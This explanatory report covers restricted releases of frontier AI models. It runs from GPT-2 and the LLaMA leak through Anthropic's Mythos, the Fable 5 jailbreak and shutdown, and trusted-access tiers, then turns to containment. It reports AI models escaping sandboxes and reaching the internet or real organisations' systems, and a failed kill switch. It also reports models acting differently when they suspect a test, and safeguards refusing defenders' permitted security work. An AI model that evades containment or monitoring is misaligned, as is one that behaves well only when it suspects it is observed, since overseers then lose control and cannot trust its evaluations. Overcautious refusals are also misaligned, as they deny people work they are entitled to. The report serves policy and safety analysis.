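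The same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. The company also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's reward programme.

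No weights were stolen, which is mildly reassuring because it is consistent with Anthropic keeping them separate from its office systems. But Cathedral's agents needed half a day, while an SL3 attacker on RAND's scale may have several months. Salary records and internal messages could also help such an attacker choose which employee to bribe or impersonate next.

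## Restricted releases from GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5

Restrictions can end in ways other than theft. Since 2019, outsiders have rebuilt one restricted model, leaked another and apparently guessed the web address of a third. In June 2026, the US government forced a fourth model offline three days after its public release.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had described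 its method publicly, so withholding the weights delayed only people who lacked the money or skill to repeat the training. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is hard to interpret, because the staged release may have prevented misuse or the model may never have been very dangerous.

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers from June 2020 and let people apply to use it through an API, with a waiting list until November 2021. The company wanted to sell access and to be able to cut off customers who misused the model. No theft of the weights is publicly known. Almost two years passed after GPT-3's release before Meta offered outsiders a model of the same size, and then only to approved researchers. The restriction lasted much longer than GPT-2's, partly because GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large and cost far more to reproduce.

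In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA by sending the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. It wanted academics to study a strong model without making it available to everyone. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies spread faster than Meta could get websites to remove them. One person's leak had permanently ended the restriction, whereas OpenAI could cut off a GPT-3 customer who broke the rules by closing the account.

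### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a list of organisations that could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defence, such as searching their own code for flaws or testing their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and asked partners to share what they learned.

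Anthropic restricted access to the model because it was so good at finding previously unknown software flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The restriction was a temporary substitute for safeguards that would block dangerous answers. Anthropic didn't yet have any it trusted, and planned to test new ones on a weaker model first.

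Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* relays a report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical US systems, was not among the organisations given access to Mythos in April. The National Security Agency was already using the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June expansion went to organisations in more than 15 countries, and each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE noted that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those with access.

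Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 participants were one in a thousand. This fraction understates the project's reach, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital outside the project would benefit when a partner repaired the operating system the hospital uses, but it would still have to find the flaws in software that no partner maintains.

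### The users Anthropic didn't choose

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation its reporters had seen. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints much of what the person told Bloomberg, though Anthropic confirmed far less.

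| Question | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | The company was investigating a report that they had | Yes, regularly, from launch day |
| How did they reach it? | The report concerned one outside contractor's environment | With one member's permissions as a contract worker, and a guess at the model's address |
| What did they do with it? | No comment | They built simple websites and sent no cybersecurity requests |
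| Did they reach anything else? | No evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment | Yes, other unreleased Anthropic models |

The group guessed the address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models, had revealed that format.

The demonstration is good evidence that the group reached Mythos Preview. But the claim that its members did nothing harmful comes only from the unnamed person, whose permissions they had used and who had a motive to make the episode sound innocent. The person also said that the group chose harmless tasks partly to avoid Anthropic's notice. If so, a classifier for dangerous requests would not have flagged the group's requests, and only a check on who was sending them could have caught the group. Anthropic may not have known about the access before Bloomberg asked.

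David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people inside the chosen companies probably had access. This is a useful correction to counting organisations. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in somebody who shouldn't be there. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. In this case the access didn't even come from a Glasswing partner, so vetting the partners more strictly would not have helped. (Lindner also said China must already have got in, but offered no evidence for it.)

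The access restriction therefore seems to have failed on its first day, against people who were merely curious. But they could only use the model on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic, unlike Meta with LLaMA, could block the route once it knew about it.

### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of staff working on Fable's safeguards in the month before the launch. Testers from the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

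Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, then found a way past the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

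| Date in June and July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable |
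| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. American citizens could in principle have kept using both. But that evening the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting out everyone to be sure of complying. It explained on 30 June that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country a person is in, but not which passport they hold. A provider can restrict access only by what it knows about its users, and providers had never needed to know the nationality of hundreds of millions of them.

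The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated the use of a hosted model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of software that people use remotely without receiving the code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

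If the department's interpretation holds, a government can control by nationality who uses a hosted model, much as it controls who may receive sensitive equipment. It can also do so privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Such letters are routine for chip exports to particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

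### How serious the jailbreak was

Most outsiders know Amazon's findings only through people who took sides over them. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails that separated the consumer product from Mythos's hacking skills. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. According to IAPP, a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

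Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Fable had found a few flaws this way, which Anthropic described as minor and already known, and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

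Several security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to examine Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the ordinary questions defenders ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). O'Brien reports that Stamos had also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. Stamos thought Fable's ability to write a demonstration of a flaw, which is routine in security work, had alarmed the White House (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)).

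In terms of marginal risk, Anthropic has the better argument about the finding itself, because withdrawing Fable keeps very little from an attacker if Haiku 4.5 can do the same thing. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own tests, but Anthropic named the models, so Amazon or the government could have challenged it.

The officials were more reasonably worried about what else the technique might unlock. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards within two days of release, and only those safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's skills. Showing that other models can match the examples in a report doesn't establish how far a determined attacker could take the same technique. Anthropic answered that nobody had extended it to anything dangerous. It added that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely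 strong. FAR.AI's failure to find a cheap universal jailbreak in July also suggests that they were strong, though it tested Fable after the repair.

Barring foreigners was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. It would make more sense as a response to spying. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. That claim comes from one unnamed person, and Anthropic said officials never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, the failure was in the controls on who could use Mythos and had little to do with Fable's safeguards.

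### The repair and its price

Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable have a "safety margin". They block openly dangerous and ambiguous requests, as well as some that are probably harmless, such as certain routine code checks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier should therefore still only get responses to harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and says Amazon's technique falls within it. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories of the open letter said the original safeguards were so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

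To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

The repair may have added little safety. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the service passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and written the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The repair could still be valuable if it also stops more dangerous versions of the technique that nobody has found yet.

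Mythos 5 returned on 26 June to a set of American organisations, including their foreign employees, while Fable stayed offline for five more days. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because officials trusted a short list of users more than a classifier.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision because no agreed test existed for when a jailbreak should lead to a shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can learn of it. The company is working on the details with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.

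The proposal helps explain the quarrel. Amazon's technique needed little effort and was easy to describe, so it would score high on the last two points. By Anthropic's account, it added almost nothing to existing tools, so it would score near the bottom on the first. Such a scale would have given both sides something to measure, although they would still have had to agree on how much weight to give each point. A company that helps write the scale also has an interest in a result that keeps its models on sale.

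### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was negotiating the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had shown the model to the government in advance, and officials asked for a limited initial release. About 20 customers got access on 26 June. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved each customer individually.

The concern was again hacking. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol rivalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but never completed a working one by itself. Before the release, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

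The company accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to making it normal, saying it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing, without any law or process, who got the model. The preview lasted 13 days. The administration approved a general release, and Sol opened to the public on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026).

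OpenAI wanted to use the preview partly to learn whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Twenty customers could tell it a good deal about that, but very little about how well the safeguards would stop criminals, since customers whom both OpenAI and the government have approved are the people least likely to attempt misuse. The delay may have helped officials finish their own tests.

This way of releasing models continued after July. In early August, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

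### What one case can prove

A single case can prove that something is possible. The LLaMA leak showed that weights can become public even when access is limited to approved researchers, and the events of June 2026 showed that a provider's own government may intervene after a model is public.

Estimating how often such incidents happen would take many more cases, and the famous ones are a skewed sample for the same reasons as the providers' threat reports. The press doesn't report on contractors who had access to a restricted model and didn't share it, and a careful intruder would not have shown Bloomberg any screenshots.

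The cases are weakest as evidence that restrictions prevented harm. Nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview if they had been able to buy it in April, and the flaws that Glasswing partners found don't show this. The June shutdown, which made a strong model unavailable for 19 days, is a poor natural experiment. Fable had been public for only three days beforehand, far too short a period for comparison, and attackers still had all the older models.

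### Applying for fewer refusals

Since October, the main way to use a Mythos model has been to apply. Anthropic turned its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers on 6 October and is moving Glasswing's members into the highest. This is the current arrangement, according to Anthropic:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
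| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2. Within six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organisations by hand to accepting applications from independent researchers on an ordinary paid plan. The change came six weeks after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. By then, keeping Mythos from most defenders had become harder to justify, though Anthropic had said in June it intended to widen the programme.

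The higher tiers have much stricter requirements. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs a recognised accreditation, public credit for finding a flaw, or at least two certified testers plus proof of recent work. It must also check its employees' backgrounds and use devices it controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized access.

Some of these rules address weaknesses that earlier cases exposed. The Defense tier's API keys currently expire after seven days, and from 15 December the tier won't allow API keys at all. With the seven-day limit, the criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have lost it after one week, unless they could also steal its replacement. Limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who might give a friend access, but would not have stopped the group that got in through a contractor's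 account in April.

### What the checks cost defenders

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff asked their usual hosted model to help investigate, but it refused. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) recounts that they switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which took extra time. Bianco, who works at Cisco's threat research group, Talos, points out that Hugging Face had an unusual advantage because its business is hosting open models. Most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

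Refusals also interrupt smaller jobs. Techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude Code found a security problem in a software engineer's own product, but a safeguard stopped it from making the one-line fix. The engineer objected to applying for an exemption, which would have meant showing a passport or identity card, waiting several days and letting Anthropic keep data about the product. An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, confirmed the problem and helped to fix it.

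The complaint comes from a single angry blog post and is partly about a classifier error. Anthropic's rules let anyone use its public models to patch known problems without applying, but that permission helps little when the classifier blocks the work. The stated target for waiting time has fallen from seven business days, in the October version of the programme's page, to two days for the lowest tier now.

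Both writers argue that criminals avoid these restrictions by using open-weight models without safeguards. In the hospital example, the extortionist would already be at work while the engineer was filling in forms. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, similarly told SC Media in June that policy binds defenders but not attackers. The argument has become stronger as open-weight models have improved.

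However, Anthropic's September threat report describes criminals who stole keys, invented identities and paid resellers to use Claude. They probably would not have done this if a free model had served them equally well. Many attackers evidently still wanted the hosted models, at least until August, and each obstacle took some effort to overcome. How free and hosted models compare also depends on the task. GLM-5.3 could confirm a one-line mistake as well as the engineer needed, so restricting Fable for that kind of work does little except frustrate users. A restriction withholds more from criminals planning a long attack on a defended network, because the best hosted models were still months ahead at that task.

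The providers acknowledge that they block honest users. Anthropic says it knowingly accepted more false alarms so that it could offer Fable's other abilities to everyone, and it expects to reduce the false alarms over time. OpenAI gives a similar warning about GPT-5.6, whose service may also pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Their main remedy is trusted access programmes, in which defenders give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic says that a separate company, Persona, collects and stores the pictures of identity documents, under a contract that limits what it can do with them. Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. This may reassure people who don't want an AI company to hold a copy of their passport, although Persona still holds one.

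Anthropic plans a system that keeps request data in the customer's own cloud, for companies that don't want Anthropic to store it. The system is not yet generally available, but customers who already have an exemption can keep that exemption.

Anthropic warns that the model may still refuse approved users work that their tier allows. Security firms need separate permission to use the model for clients, and they can't yet offer a product that lets clients give the model their own instructions. When reviewing applications, Anthropic considers who the applicant's customers are and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. A competent security team may therefore be rejected because of the country it works in or because it mainly serves the police or the armed forces. More paperwork won't help such a team, and an open-weight model may be the best one it can get.

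## Containing what the model itself does

Vetting users more strictly doesn't limit what a model can do once it is running. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had no customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company had no plans to release. During an internal test of hacking skills, it got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet.

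### What a staff-only model can reach

Companies often give a model more power internally than they give the version customers use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies may let internal models read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An internal agent may also be able to change the company's own systems, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Some researchers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with their work.

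OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, internal use and release. During research, the model trains and runs in isolation. Staff then use it for ordinary work outside that isolation. There, 日本時事新聞 reports, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this step as a major change in risk, and from then on relies less on containment and more on the model's training, on classifiers and on monitoring.

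Restricting a model to staff can leave it where it has the widest permissions. The research stage has its own dangers, because the model may not have finished safety training and researchers may run it on a larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, less likely to cause catastrophic harm when customers use it than when Anthropic uses it internally.

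### The parts of containment

Containment limits what a running model can reach. Suppose the hospital engineer from the earlier example has an agent install and test the repair. The agent has to run code on one test machine, but it doesn't need patient records or internet access.

| Part | At the hospital | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | The agent works on a copy of the server | Damage to the live server | Harm through any connection the copy still has |
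| Network rules | The copy can't connect to patient records or the internet | Attacks on other systems, and data leaving the hospital | Harm on the test machine itself |
| Narrow permissions | The agent's password opens only the test machine and expires that evening | Use of one task's access for something else | Misuse of the access the task does need |
| Logging and monitoring | The agent can't edit the record of its commands | Harm going unnoticed for long | Harm before anyone looks |
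| A way to halt | Staff can cut off the model's output | Further harm after the order | Harm before the order |

Isolation, network rules and narrow permissions reduce the chance that something goes wrong, while monitoring and the ability to halt the agent limit how long a problem lasts. Monitoring and halting are each of little use without the other, because someone has to notice the problem and be able to stop the agent.

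### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a training task in which it had to identify a person from biographical clues. It had a stored copy of the web to search. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

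Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also describes a failed kill switch.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this training, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk was acceptable. According to the company, as quoted by IANS, the argument depended on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but neither assumption covered a failed shutdown.

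The company stopped the run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty can make a model less likely to repeat an action, but it can't undo what the model has already done.

Asking a chatbot for help is a mild offence, far less serious than the July break-in. The pause makes more sense as a response to the gap itself, which a model with a more dangerous aim could also have used.

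OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, it puts three barriers around them: a sandbox that limits each model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Groups of its strongest models continually test these barriers by trying to get through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for a company's own testers to find such weaknesses, but finding them in all three areas suggests there may be more.

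The company also built a central halt system, the Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that produce the output, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to include a stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research jobs stop as well. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because servers briefly store the result of a permission check, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

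The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or program orders the halt. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to detect an escape and the automatic stop worked this time, the model would be outside for a little under 16 minutes, instead of more than two and a half hours as in September. Criminals using Claude once took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so the September delay was almost long enough for an attack of that kind. Detection would account for about 96% of the shorter time, so a faster halt would hardly help.

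These figures are OpenAI's own. There is more outside evidence for the July break-in, because two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations.

### Tests that reached real systems

Containment can also fail because somebody set it up wrongly. After OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, Anthropic searched records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes Claude models getting into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

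The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant ones. It then searched about 481 million, using software to pick out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and Claude to review them. It found no further cases as serious as the four. The logs made this search possible, but they didn't help limit the harm because nobody looked at the relevant ones for seven months.

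UK AISI deliberately left internet access on for a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

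Mythos 5 was available only to a few approved users, and a government safety institute is about as trustworthy as users get. Nobody involved wanted to attack anyone, so the vetting had not failed.

Anthropic responded partly by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts that risk at low instead of very low, because the incidents had made the company less certain.

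### The same weak sandbox, different models

Anthropic tested whether models use gaps in containment by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

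The sandbox was weak for all three models, so containment can't explain why Mythos 5's rate was more than twelve times as high as Mythos 5.2's. The difference must come from the models, so this is a result about model-level control. Mythos 5.2's lower rate doesn't seem to be due to a lack of skill, since Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it is also better at finding software flaws. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much.

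The figures probably come from Siren, a test described two weeks later in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task and places something useful just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but go on to misaligned behaviour much less often than earlier models did. If this is the same test, the 3.1% counts only the misaligned behaviour, and Mythos 5.2 reaches outside the sandbox considerably more often.

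The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so none of these percentages applies to ordinary work. They are more useful when combined with an estimate of how often real sandboxes have gaps. As an invented example, suppose a company runs a million agent jobs a month and one in a thousand has both a gap and something tempting behind it.

| | Gap in 1 of 1,000 jobs | Gap in 1 of 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
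| Model that uses 39% of gaps | 390 incidents | 39 incidents |
| Model that uses 3.1% of gaps | 31 incidents | About 3 incidents |

In this example, making gaps ten times rarer helps about as much as replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2, and a company that does both gets both benefits. The number of approved users affects the result only if fewer users run fewer jobs.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried measures that did not change the weights. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a tool for reporting weaknesses, and used a system called auto mode to check actions before they ran. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 25% to 1%. Since one of the measures is an explanation of the rules, some of the original behaviour may have come from unclear instructions.

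### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score will be better than its behaviour elsewhere would justify.

In an automated audit, a judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal calculations found the same tendency. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the audit figures from Anthropic's documentation and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour.

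A rough calculation indicates how much suspicion of being tested could have lowered Mythos 5.2's violation rate. Suppose the model also treated 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and never broke out in those. Its violation rate in the other 57% would then be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. For suspicion to explain the whole difference, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise a test in about 92% of scenarios (1 − 3.1/39) and never break out in those.

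That is more plausible than it sounds. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This was a different test, though, and a model can consider that possibility without acting on it. The improvement over Mythos 5 is probably at least partly real, but the published figures leave its size very uncertain.

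A model that wrongly suspects its work is an exercise may also be less careful. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated, but the systems it broke into were real. Network rules have an advantage here because they block a connection whatever the model believes.

### Intruders who take over an AI tool

Even when an AI tool is working normally, people who break into the organisation using it can take control of the tool and gain whatever permissions it has.

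In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

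An identity check wouldn't keep such an intruder out, just as it wouldn't stop someone using a stolen API key. The same could happen at the hospital, where an extortionist who took over the engineer's agent would get all of the agent's access. That would be the whole network if the agent held an administrator's password, but only one test machine for a few hours if its password opened just that machine until the evening. Narrow permissions therefore limit the damage from both a misbehaving model and a human intruder, and the hospital can set them without knowing which to expect.

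It is less clear that narrower permissions would have helped Binance much. If Segal is right about the other steps, the thieves could do a great deal without AI, and with months to prepare they might have found another way in.

Kwon and Casper point out that staff can often change an internal system's instructions and connections, so an employee with the right permissions could use it to cause harm, or cause harm by accident with badly written instructions. A provider that restricts a model to its own staff still has to limit what each of them can make it do.

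### Rules that start at release

Amos Toh wrote *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, in October 2026. Toh argued that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A legal duty that begins when a company releases a model would never apply to an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

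Existing rules have this weakness to varying degrees. In January, Kwon and Casper compared European, Californian and New York rules with a proposed US federal law. The federal proposal is the clearest example, since officials could enforce it only after a company released a system. California and New York do address internal use, but neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duties apply. Companies in both states would give officials summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and nobody independent would verify the summaries. The EU's rules seem to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those used only for scientific research.

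Internal systems also change constantly, whereas a product usually has distinct versions that an official can examine. Under the EU rules, the provider decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

The law's wording may be the easier part to fix. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the subject, found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public release. Officials have a harder time finding out what a company is running. Users, journalists and independent researchers quickly notice problems with a public model, but they can't examine one that only staff can use. The public learned of Anthropic's four incidents because the company searched its own records and published the results.

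Some proposals would give officials more information. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) agrees that risks now appear earlier, during development, but the institute wants to help companies develop good practice rather than impose requirements.

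In September, OpenAI already had a safety case and the shutdown still failed, so documents alone would not have been enough. An outside inspector could have asked OpenAI to show that a running job stops on command. This test is fairly easy to run and doesn't require the company to reveal how it trains its models.

Rules that only delay release could even increase the risk from internal use. A company that has to wait three months before selling a model can still use it on its own code and research, with wide permissions and no outside users to notice when something goes wrong.
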